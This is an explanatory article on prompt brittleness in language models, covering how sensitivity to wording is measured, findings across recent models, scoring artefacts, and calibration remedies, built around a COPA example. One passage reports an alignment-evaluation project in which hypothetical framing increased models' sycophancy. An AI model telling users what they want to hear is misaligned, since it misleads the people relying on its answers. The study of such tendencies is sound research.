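# Training-time and inference-time methods for making language models robust to prompt wording

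## What is prompt brittleness, and where can it be treated?

A large language model continues the text a user gives it, which is called the prompt. Prompt brittleness, also called prompt sensitivity, is a change in the model's output or accuracy when the prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning stays the same. Some remedies work on the prompt or the answer while the model is in use, and others train the model to react less to wording.

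A question from COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a test of everyday causal reasoning, illustrates prompt brittleness. The premise is "My view of the movie screen was blocked". The two candidate causes are "The couple behind me was whispering" and "A tall person was sitting in front of me", and the second is correct. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) gave this question to a small model, Llama3.2-1B, in seven wordings. The model picks the tall person when "Select the most plausible cause:" comes between the premise and the options. It picks the whispering couple when the premise is instead followed by "because..." and then "Choose between:", with the same options in the same order. It answers correctly for three of the seven wordings.

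Sadrieh chose this extreme example from the COPA questions on which the model's answers varied most, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Sadrieh had already trained the model on many differently worded prompts, though not on COPA.

### From prompt to answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a longer answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these steps:

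$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer token at position *t*, and $y_{<t}$ are the answer tokens before it. The two movie-screen prompts are different token sequences, so they are different inputs to this calculation. To answer both the same way, the model must have learned that they are equivalent requests.

There are two common ways to get an answer from these probabilities. The first is to generate text by greedy decoding, which repeatedly appends the most probable next token, and compare the result with the expected answer. In the running example, the model always reproduced one of the two options, which begin with "The" and "A", so its answer depends on which of those two tokens is more probable at the first step. The second way is to compute $p(y\mid x)$ for each listed option and choose the one with the highest probability, even if the model would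 have generated something else.

The amount of brittleness measured can depend on whether a test ranks fixed answer options or scores generated text. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, used both methods and found larger differences between formats when they scored generated text. According to Sadrieh, this is to be expected because ranking only requires the right option to stay slightly ahead of the others, so a model can look steady under ranking while the text it would write changes a good deal with the wording. Generated text is the more realistic test because a deployed system usually has no list of options to rank.

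Each of the seven wordings is a template, which has a fixed wording and layout with slots for each example of a task. Any other COPA premise and its two options would fit into the same slots. Sclar and colleagues describe a template more formally, as a series of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Spacing, such as a pair of vertical bars, joins the fields. They treat two templates as equivalent if the structure and descriptors match and only casing, separators, spacing or the numbering of options differ. That definition is strict enough to guarantee the same meaning, but it excludes rewording, and the COPA templates differ by much more than punctuation.

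### Which changes should make no difference

A perturbation is any change made to a prompt. The table sorts the perturbations that studies of brittleness use. The paraphrase is one of Sadrieh's templates, and the other changes to the movie-screen question are made up for illustration.

| Perturbation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Separators, line breaks, casing, option labels | "(A)" and "(B)" in place of dashes before the options |
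| Typos | Letters and spaces, including split or merged words | "My veiw of the moive screen was blocked" |
| Word substitution | Single words, swapped for near-synonyms | "Select the most probable cause:" |
| Paraphrase | The whole instruction, sometimes also its position | "because... Choose between:" |
| Irrelevant cue | Added text with no bearing on the right answer | "This question matters a lot to me." |

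Papers differ in how they classify prompt changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation suite from Meta's FAIR laboratory and two universities, classes both typos and spacing errors as word-level changes. It counts characters added to the beginning and end of a prompt as padding, and personas or emotional phrases as augmentation. Some irrelevant cues, such as emotional phrases, favour neither option, whereas others, such as "I think it was the couple", push towards a particular wrong answer.

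All of this assumes that the change is harmless. Romanou and colleagues call a perturbation meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. They had GPT-5 apply this criterion to 2,400 questions altered with the four kinds of word-level change most likely to violate it, and GPT-5 found five failures. For example, splitting the phrase "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a relation between quantities ambiguous. GPT-5 is also one of the models they evaluate, which is not ideal, but it agreed with three human annotators in 94% of cases on a smaller sample.

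Templates written by people need checking too. Sadrieh checked PromptSource, a public collection of such templates, by hand and removed many of them. Some turned a sentence-completion exercise into topic classification, which is a different task. Another was a prompt to identify what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" is asking for. The correct answer was "other location", which nobody could guess without seeing the dataset's list of categories. If such templates stay in, they lower every model's worst-case score, which looks like brittleness.

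The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is harmless. Replacing "cause" with "effect" in the movie-screen prompt changes only one word, but it produces a different question, and the model should treat it as one. Models can also be less sensitive to a prompt than they should be. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) cites experiments in which models did well on a task even though the instructions were irrelevant or misleading. A method that made a model ignore its instructions would score very well on consistency.

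A model can also be consistently wrong. A second version of Llama3.2-1B, which Sadrieh trained by a different method, answers the movie-screen question correctly under all seven templates. But given "The couple got engaged" and a choice between their planning a wedding and their taking some time apart, it predicts time apart under all seven.

### Where one can intervene

The obvious first treatment is to find a prompt wording that works and use it every time. On the six high-variance COPA questions that Sadrieh lists, the template "Select the most plausible cause:" gets five right, while the other six templates get between two and four. This template was picked and scored on the same six questions, so its advantage is known only in hindsight. Prompt optimisation automates the search for such wordings by scoring candidates on a set of examples. Self-correction also changes the prompt, but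 it does so by having a model rewrite a damaged or awkward instruction before carrying it out.

Calibration leaves the prompt as it is and adjusts the answer probabilities. Suppose the premise about the movie screen gives way to a placeholder with no content, such as "N/A", and the whispering couple still comes out ahead. The template must then favour that option regardless of the question, and one can correct for this before reading off the real answer. (In other writing on machine learning, calibration often means matching a model's stated confidence to its accuracy. That is a separate matter.)

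Another option is aggregation, which runs several wordings of one prompt and combines the answers by a vote or an average. In the running example the vote fails, since four templates favour the couple and three the tall person. The majority is right on only two of Sadrieh's six questions. These questions are not a fair test of voting, because they were picked for having the most varied answers, and so the votes are nearly tied. They do show that voting depends on most of the wordings already leading to the right answer. Averaging the probabilities could give a different result in the running example if the model were confident under the three correct templates and unsure under the four wrong ones.

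All of these are inference-time methods, which leave the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. Searching for a prompt or taking a vote can work with only the text a model returns, so a customer of a commercial service can do either. Calibration needs the answer probabilities, which such services do not always provide.

Training-time methods change the model's weights, so they require access to the weights or a provider that offers training as a service. Most build on instruction fine-tuning, which takes a model that has only learned to continue text and trains it further on tasks written as instructions with target responses. This training adjusts the weights to make the target responses more probable. The standard version uses one template per dataset, and the simplest way to make the model less brittle is to use several. For the movie-screen question, training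 would include both "Select the most plausible cause:" and "because... Choose between:", with the tall person as the target in each case. More elaborate methods also add a penalty when the model's outputs or internal representations differ between equivalent prompts.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose scaled product it adds:

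$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank *r* is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a scaling constant. With a rank of 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Sadrieh used this setting for two models with 8 billion parameters but trained all the weights of two smaller ones, so differences in results across model sizes may partly reflect the training method.

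### Why brittleness matters

Published evaluations often report one score for one wording of the prompt. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, a single perturbation changed the ranking of six open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) in 63% of cases. Two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, also lost accuracy. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the separator between the worked examples in a prompt can by itself shift accuracy by 30 points. Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suits one model may not suit another, so giving every model the same format does not make the comparison fair.

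Developers only partly control the wording of prompts in a deployed system. Users make typos and can't know that one phrasing works better than another. Where software fills in a prompt template, a developer who tidies the line breaks may change some of the system's decisions without noticing.

Safety tests have the same weakness, and more is at stake. A test that uses only one wording cannot show whether a result reflects a stable tendency of the model or an accident of phrasing, so a model might pass it and still misbehave when real prompts are worded differently. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) therefore reran its test on prompts rewritten in the first person, as bulleted lists, with emotional phrases, and with typos and missing words. Another rewrite added coded language such as "looking for a clean-cut all-American type". This changes more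 than the wording because it hints at a discriminatory preference, so a changed decision there would mean something different from a changed decision after a typo.

### The usual case for training

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) states the common argument against inference-time methods, that they are effective but "add algorithmic overhead and do not generalize, requiring rerunning at test time". Sadrieh's thesis explains that calibration needs new estimates for each setting, prompt search starts again when the task changes, voting multiplies the number of calls to the model, and the brittleness returns as soon as the method is removed. On this view, training takes a lot of compute once but adds none per query.

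The argument is plausible, but it groups together methods that use compute in rather different ways. A vote over seven templates requires seven model calls for every question. A prompt search may take a lot of compute for each new task and then add almost none per question, somewhat like training. A prompt that works for one task or model may not work for another, so it has to be tested on each.

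The case for training also assumes that what a model learns from the wordings and tasks in its training data will transfer to others. The Llama model in the running example was trained on many wordings of dozens of other tasks, but its answers to the movie-screen question still split four to three.

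## How brittle are current models, and how is it measured?

The four-to-three split on the movie-screen question is the result for one example. Researchers have to summarise thousands of such results to describe a whole model, and some summaries hide most of the brittleness.

### Accuracy across templates

Let $s_{jl}$ be the score on question *j* under template *l*: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With *m* questions, the accuracy under template *l* is

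$$A_l=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_{jl}$$

Three common measures need only these accuracies:

$$\text{spread}=\max_l A_l-\min_l A_l$$

$$\text{worst-template score}=\min_l A_l$$

$$\text{performance drop rate}=1-\frac{A_{\text{perturbed}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

The spread is the gap between the scores of the best and worst templates. The worst-template score is the system's accuracy if users happen to use the least favourable wording. The performance drop rate is the fraction of the original accuracy that a perturbation removes, so a 20-point loss gives a rate of 25% for a model that starts at 80% and 50% for one that starts at 40%.

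All three average over the questions before they compare templates. Suppose a model answers four questions under two templates:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Template B | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |

The spread is zero, and so is the performance drop rate for a switch from A to B. But the switch makes every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right.

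### Variation on single questions

Local variance detects this because it compares the templates on each question first and averages afterwards. With *k* templates, and $\bar{s}_j$ as the mean score on question *j*, it is

$$\text{LV}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\left(s_{jl}-\bar{s}_j\right)^2$$

In the example, each question has one right answer and one wrong one, so its local variance is 0.25, the maximum for right-or-wrong scores. The movie-screen question has three right answers out of seven, so its local variance is 0.245.

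Sadrieh links the two views with a pair of spans. The global span is the spread defined above. The local span is the gap between the best and worst template on each question, averaged over the questions. The interaction fraction compares them:

$$\rho=1-\frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}},\qquad \text{local span}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\max_l s_{jl}-\min_l s_{jl}\right)$$

The global span can't exceed the local span, so the interaction fraction lies between 0 and 1. A fraction of 1 means that no template is better than another overall, as in the four-question example, where the global span is 0 and the local span is 1. If template A had been right on all four questions and B only on the first two, both spans would be 0.5 and the fraction would be 0. A developer could then remove the brittleness by always using A.

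Sadrieh fine-tuned four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and computed the interaction fraction on 11 datasets that were not used in the fine-tuning. The fraction averaged 54%, which means that comparing the best and worst templates misses, on average, more than half of the variation on individual examples. It was above 70% on ANLI, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, where it decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. It was 15% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, because a few templates did badly on almost every example.

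The fraction was lower for larger models, falling from 66% to 41% between the small and large Qwen models but only from 57% to 53% between the two Llama models. On COPA, the source of the movie-screen question, it fell from 72% to 37% for Llama and from 80% to 26% for Qwen.

A high interaction fraction can result from random guessing as well as from learned, odd preferences for particular wordings. If a model guessed afresh between two options for every template, each template would score about 50% over many questions, yet nearly every question would have some right and some wrong answers, so the fraction would be close to 1. Using more templates also makes it likelier that at least one will give a different result from the others on a given question. Sadrieh used 15 templates for ANLI and 5 for HellaSwag, which may account for some of the difference between them. The fraction also doesn't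 measure how much brittleness there is, only what kind.

Sadrieh concludes that a remedy has to work on individual examples, because choosing or reweighting templates cannot remove an interaction. This is correct, but it is not by itself an argument for training, because voting over several templates also works on individual examples.

### Why failures can look like stability

A model that gets a question wrong under every template has zero variance on it. If the example above had four more questions that the model failed under both templates, local variance would drop from 0.25 to 0.125, even though the model's results on the first four would be the same.

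Sadrieh therefore computes the variance only on solvable examples, those the model gets right under at least one template. This restores the figure of 0.25. Questions that the model always gets right stay in because its stability on them is real. Most scores in the thesis measure how much of the expected answer appears in the generated text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sadrieh counts an example as solved when its score reaches 0.375. A higher threshold raises the variance for every method but doesn't change the ranking of the best ones.

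Other papers use measures closely related to local variance. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses PromptSensiScore, which Zhuo and colleagues introduced in 2024. When answers are scored right or wrong, PromptSensiScore is the share of template pairs whose scores differ on a question, averaged over questions. It equals the local variance multiplied by $2k/(k-1)$, so for a fixed number of templates $k$, the two measures rank models in the same order.

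Romanou and colleagues split the total variance of a model's scores into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}$$

The first part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second is the local variance. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}$ divided by the total variance. This score can be large even for a very accurate model, because a model that is nearly always right has little total variance.

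### The early findings

Older models could score very differently on equivalent prompts. Sclar and colleagues found differences of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested paraphrases, collecting more than 6.5 million evaluation results from 20 models on 39 tasks. Changing the paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

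In a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues, cited by Sadrieh, a larger Llama-2-chat model was no less sensitive to prompt wording than a smaller one. The standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model scored 9% with its worst prompt and 45 points higher with its best.

### Frontier and reasoning models

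Newer models show smaller gaps, but gaps remain. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, and several open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the loss of accuracy under the most harmful variant of each kind of perturbation, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Personas, emotional phrases and similar additions | Paraphrase |
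|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4% | 21.6% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

Typos and spacing errors hurt every model by a similar amount, whatever its size. Padding around the prompt did far more damage to the small Llama model than to the commercial ones. Paraphrases did almost no harm to any model except GPT-5. The harm may have been small because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model that rewrites a question may also tidy it up and make it easier.

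These figures are probably too high, because choosing the most harmful variant in each group also selects for bad luck. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from the randomness of generation. They therefore treat their estimate that wording accounts for up to half of a model's variance as an upper bound. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which many evaluators use to save computation, and it might have done better with more.

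*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found much less brittleness in eight models with reasoning switched on, meaning that they wrote out a chain of thought before answering. The models answered questions from the American law school admission test, 1,037 in all, under three prompts: a simple request for the answer, a prompt that assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and an instruction to reply with only a single letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and a statistical test of equivalence put the differences for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 within two percentage points.

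Equal accuracy can hide changes on single questions, as the four-question example showed, but for GPT-5 this could affect at most 4% of questions. A question can change only if GPT-5 gets it wrong under at least one prompt, and its error rates under the three prompts add up to 4%. Many more questions could change for the two small models in the study. The one with 7 billion parameters scored between 57% and 58% under all three prompts, and we can't tell from these totals whether it got the same questions right each time.

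Ku's results also show that a small test can easily mislead. On a single 77-question exam, the other small model scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts. The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the 1,037 questions.

It's unclear how much of GPT-5's stability on the law questions comes from reasoning. Ku did not add typos or other noise, and a model that scores 98% on a test may be stable because the questions are easy for it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports mixed results on a different task, scoring how well a sequence of actions fulfils an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrases of the instruction but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Within a model family, sensitivity tended to increase with size.

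The wording that works better for one capable model can work worse for another. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on electricity-grid calculations, and one change of prompt format raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73% but cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than 20% off in at least nine cases out of ten, whatever the format. The paper suggests that format matters most for models in a middle band, which can do the task but not reliably. This would fit the law-school results for models above the band and the argument about solvable examples for models below it. However, the suggestion is based on only three models, and which models fall in the band depends on the task, since the same model can be near-perfect on one task and hopeless on another.

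Most of this work measures skill. Much less is known about how wording affects alignment evaluations, which test for traits such as dishonesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A five-day project in mid-2026 tested 14 models on three such evaluations with 26 rewordings. The results were noisy and showed no clear link between a model's general capability and its sensitivity to wording. Unlike many larger studies, the project also repeated the original prompt 20 times to measure how much the scores varied by chance. In the sycophancy test, rewording moved the scores of almost all models by more than repetition did, but the difference was less clear in the tests of honesty and persuasion.

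Presenting a request as hypothetical had the most consistent effect, increasing sycophancy, especially in weaker models. But a hypothetical request is arguably a different request, so this may not be brittleness in the strict sense. The project used only two or three base prompts per evaluation, which is enough to show that wording sometimes matters for alignment tests but not how much.

### Is brittleness an artefact of scoring?

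Some measured brittleness may come from the scoring rather than the model, and Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of it does. If one template leads a model to give the correct option as "(2)" and another leads it to write the option out in full, a program that looks for the letter B may mark both answers wrong.

One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and compared conventional automatic scoring with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the open model Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable. The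 average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when the order never changes, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Conventional automatic scoring can work as well as the judge. On the MATH benchmark, where the scoring program recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, both methods gave a rank correlation of 0.96. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the results on ARC-Challenge.

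This is good evidence that rigid scoring can create very large spreads. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method in this study ranked the options by probability. But Sclar and colleagues found larger gaps with generated text than with ranking, so ranking does not always exaggerate brittleness.

The same paper also contains the best evidence that real brittleness remains. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, the figure they emphasise, but for the other 80 of the 300 it depended on the wording. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the wording mattered for almost half. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy hardly moved between templates, 7 of its 50 answers changed between right and wrong. As in the four-question example,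 though in a milder form, these changes cancel out in the average, so the standard deviation of accuracy does not reflect them.

Complete agreement is a strict test, since one deviating answer out of 12 is enough to fail, and grading errors would add to the failures. Rankings did not become fully stable either. On GPQA, the judge raised the rank correlation for the four open models from 0.15 to 0.50, so their order still often changes.

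Hua and colleagues tested different templates, not typos. Rigid scoring is a less likely explanation for the losses from typos in Romanou and colleagues' study, because misspelling a question doesn't change the requested answer format. The two studies' results on paraphrases largely agree, since all the models Romanou and colleagues tested except GPT-5 lost about 1% or less. Together, the findings suggest that modern models' average accuracy depends less on which clean, sensible template is used than the early studies suggested, although individual answers still depend on the template and typos still reduce accuracy.

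### Why wording matters

Two papers from the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) look for causes. Liu and Chu look inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts at some layer, and $\Delta h=h_1-h_0$ the difference between them. If the difference is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight line near $h_0$, gives the change in the log probability of an answer token *y*:

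$$\Delta\log p(y)\approx\nabla_h\log p(y\mid h_0)^{\top}\,\Delta h$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ measures how strongly the answer reacts to small changes in the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so

$$|\Delta\log p(y)|\le\lVert\nabla_h\log p(y\mid h_0)\rVert\cdot\lVert\Delta h\rVert$$

A model is therefore guaranteed to treat the two prompts alike if it brings their hidden states close together. In an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained, pictures of the same class move closer together through most of the layers. But in the 11 language models they tested, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer, equivalent prompts moved apart. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank at the same time, but not enough to stop the bound from rising.

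The argument has gaps. A high upper bound permits a large difference in the answer but doesn't guarantee one, and the straight-line approximation is doubtful for hidden states that are far apart. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled all the classifier's vectors to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, which usually get longer in later layers of a language model. This would increase the distance between them even if their directions stayed the same.

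To test whether the distance matters causally, Liu and Chu overwrote the hidden state of one prompt with that of its equivalent partway through the calculation. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability between the two prompts was 2.49, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Overwriting a quarter of the way through the layers reduced it to 1.66, and overwriting three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, or a factor of about 2. This confirms that the difference passes through the hidden states, but the result is unsurprising because copying one prompt's state into the other makes the remaining calculation more alike almost by construction.

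Liu and Chu's comparison of perturbations is easier to interpret. Typos usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by errors in spacing, casing and punctuation, and then by synonyms for one to three words. They attribute this to the way models split text into tokens. A misspelt word breaks into unfamiliar pieces, whereas a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens intact. Accuracy losses followed the same order in most models that Romanou and colleagues tested. Liu and Chu's main text and appendix give opposite results for how replacing tokens compares with shifting their positions.

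Liu and Chu also found that the template has more influence than the question on the score a model gives the next token, before scores are converted to probabilities, in all but two small GPT-2 models. However, a template can count as influential on this measure without changing the model's answer, for example by raising the scores of all the options equally.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, look for causes of brittleness in the prompts themselves. They took 12,000 instructions, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, and had Qwen-plus respond to all 132,000 prompts. Grok-4-fast graded the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average grades had more consistent grades across variants, and a linear fit between the two explained 70% of the variation.

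Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but a simpler explanation is that grades stop at 100, so an instruction whose average is near the top has little room to vary. Easy tasks would produce the same pattern whatever their wording. Some of the variants were also deliberately vague, so lower grades for them don't necessarily indicate brittleness.

The stable instructions more often contained technical terms, such as "algorithm" or "protocol", and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". To test whether such phrases cause stability, Xie and colleagues had a program add them to prompts for six kinds of task. The standard deviation of the grades fell for all six, for example from 13.0 to 7.7 for writing code. The average grade rose for four but fell from 79 to 73 for creative writing and slightly for medical questions.

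The added phrases also changed what the prompts asked for. In the paper's example, a request for a Python function that sorts a list became a request for the QuickSort algorithm, with a required running time and instructions for empty lists. The new request has far fewer correct answers than the original. Some apparent sensitivity to wording is thus a reasonable response to an underspecified request, and users can reduce it by adding detail. Adding detail doesn't help with the movie-screen question, where all seven templates already give the model everything it needs to answer.

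## Can calibration cancel a prompt's bias?

With four of the seven templates, the model picks the whispering couple in the movie-screen question, possibly because those templates bias it towards certain answers regardless of the question. Calibration measures that bias and subtracts it, which works if the bias is the same for every question.

### Three biases

The approach comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which studied GPT-2 and the original GPT-3. Neither model had been instruction-tuned, so users often conveyed a task by placing a few solved examples before the real question, which is called few-shot prompting or in-context learning. With four film reviews labelled Positive or Negative in the prompt, changing only their order could raise the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 in the study from 54% to 93%.

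Zhao and colleagues attribute this to three biases. Majority label bias favours the answers most common among the examples. In a test of factual recall, half the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although a repeat was correct only a quarter of the time. Recency bias favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

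Common token bias is a model's tendency to choose words that were frequent in its training text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally sized categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". A category name's frequency on the web correlated moderately (0.67) with how often GPT-3 chose it.

Newer evidence supports a preference for certain label words, but not the explanation that models favor common words. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, gave five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters 20 pairs of label words, including arbitrary ones such as "fast" for a positive review and "slow" for a negative one. The models often gave nearly every input the same label, even when the prompt contained equal numbers of examples of each label in alternating order. Where one word of a pair was at least 2.5 times as common as the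 other, the models favored the more common word in only 7 of 14 cases. The model's preference on a prompt with only the answer slot predicted the favored word in 28 of 37 cases. Developers therefore have to measure the preference on the model itself.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the three biases together usually cause a simple shift in the model's output probabilities. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews, including many negative ones, a high probability of being positive. Raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 68% brought accuracy to 94%. Finding that cut-off required labelled reviews, but contextual calibration estimates it without any.

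### Contextual calibration

The method has four steps. The probabilities here are made up.

1. Keep the instructions and examples, but put "N/A" where the review would go.
2. Record the probabilities of the two labels, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.7 for Positive and 0.3 for Negative. Since "N/A" has no sentiment, a neutral prompt would have given 0.5 each.
3. Run the real review. Suppose the model gives 0.6 for Positive and 0.4 for Negative. Divide each by its "N/A" probability, which gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33.
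4. Rescale again, to 0.39 for Positive and 0.61 for Negative.

The answer changes from Positive to Negative. As a formula, for an input *x*, a label *y* and a prompt context *C* (the instructions and examples),

$$q(y\mid x,C)=\frac{p(y\mid x,C)\,/\,p(y\mid \text{N/A},C)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x,C)\,/\,p(y'\mid \text{N/A},C)}$$

With two labels, this is equivalent to moving the cut-off for Positive from 0.5 to 0.7. The review's 0.6 was above the old cut-off but below the 0.7 that the model assigned to Positive when given no review.

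The choice of placeholder matters somewhat. On a news-topic task, GPT-3's accuracy was 48.5% without calibration, 57% when calibrated with "abc" and 64.5% with "N/A". Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", an empty string and a mask marker, which raised accuracy to 66.5%.

The largest gain for GPT-3 was on the encyclopedia entries, where the 175-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 22% to 60% without examples. On news topics, the same model improved from 44% to 74% without examples and from 61% to 86% with four. In the four-example test, the standard deviation between different sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On film reviews, where GPT-3 already did well, accuracy with four examples rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%. When the prompt's wording varied across 15 formats of the film-review task, the method raised both average and worst-case accuracy and reduced the variance.

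### What a constant correction can repair

Calibration applies the same correction to every question under a given template, but it can still repair brittleness that the spread doesn't show. Suppose template A biases every prediction towards Positive and template B biases every prediction towards Negative. Clear-cut reviews get the same answer under both. Under A, the model gets borderline positive reviews right and borderline negative ones wrong, and under B it does the opposite. The two accuracies can be equal and the interaction fraction 1, as in the four-question example, so switching templates wouldn't improve accuracy. But if calibration removes both biases, the model gives the same answers under both templates.

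However, a constant correction can't change how the model ranks the reviews under a template. If the model assigns a higher probability of being positive to a negative review than to a positive one, no cut-off classifies both correctly. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) similarly argues that these methods cannot alter a model's "decision direction" and so can fail when the model is badly misaligned with the task. A constant also can't correct for a change of wording that affects each question differently. A typo in a key word probably does this, because the damage depends on the word.

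### Batch Calibration

"N/A" is also not always neutral. Some tasks have two slots. In QNLI, for example, the model decides whether the sentence in one slot answers the question in the other. With "N/A" in both slots, the texts match, which may make the model more likely to answer "yes". Contextual calibration would then penalise "yes" for every real pair. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2023) found this problem with Google's PaLM 2 models. Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of the small version, PaLM 2-S, on QNLI from 81% to 57%. On COPA, the source of the movie-screen question, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 88% to 66% when the prompt contained no examples.

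Their alternative is to estimate the bias from real inputs. Take a batch of *M* unlabelled inputs, average the log probability of each label over the batch, and subtract the average:

$$b_y=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p(y\mid x_i,C),\qquad \hat y_i=\arg\max_y\left[\log p(y\mid x_i,C)-b_y\right]$$

If a prompt leads the model to favour Positive across the whole batch, $b_y$ is higher for Positive, and subtracting it removes the advantage. The method needs no extra model calls because it reuses probabilities the model already computes. About ten inputs were enough for a good estimate, and a running average can refine it as more inputs arrive.

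Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 classification tasks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model and prompt | No calibration | Contextual calibration | Batch Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, one example per class | 66.2% | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L, one example per class | 75.2% | 77.8% | 81.1% |
| PaLM 2-S, no examples | 63.0% | 59.4% | 64.1% |

The gain nearly disappears when the prompt has no examples (last row). This makes sense if most of the bias comes from the examples, as majority label and recency bias do, but the figures in that row come from a single run. The last row may be more relevant to users of current chat models, who often give no examples.

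Calibration can raise accuracy without making a model much less sensitive to prompt wording. Zhou and colleagues also tested ten templates on RTE, where the model decides whether one text follows from another. Batch Calibration raised the average accuracy over the templates from 81.7% to 83.8%, but the spread only fell from 7.6 points to 7.2, and accuracy under one template dropped by 2 points. The test has only 277 questions, so some of these differences may be chance, but the results offer little support for the claim that calibration makes the choice of template unimportant.

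Calibration helped more with the choice of label words. Across ten pairs of labels, some of them emoji, it raised average accuracy from 71% to 81%, and nine pairs reached at least 78%.

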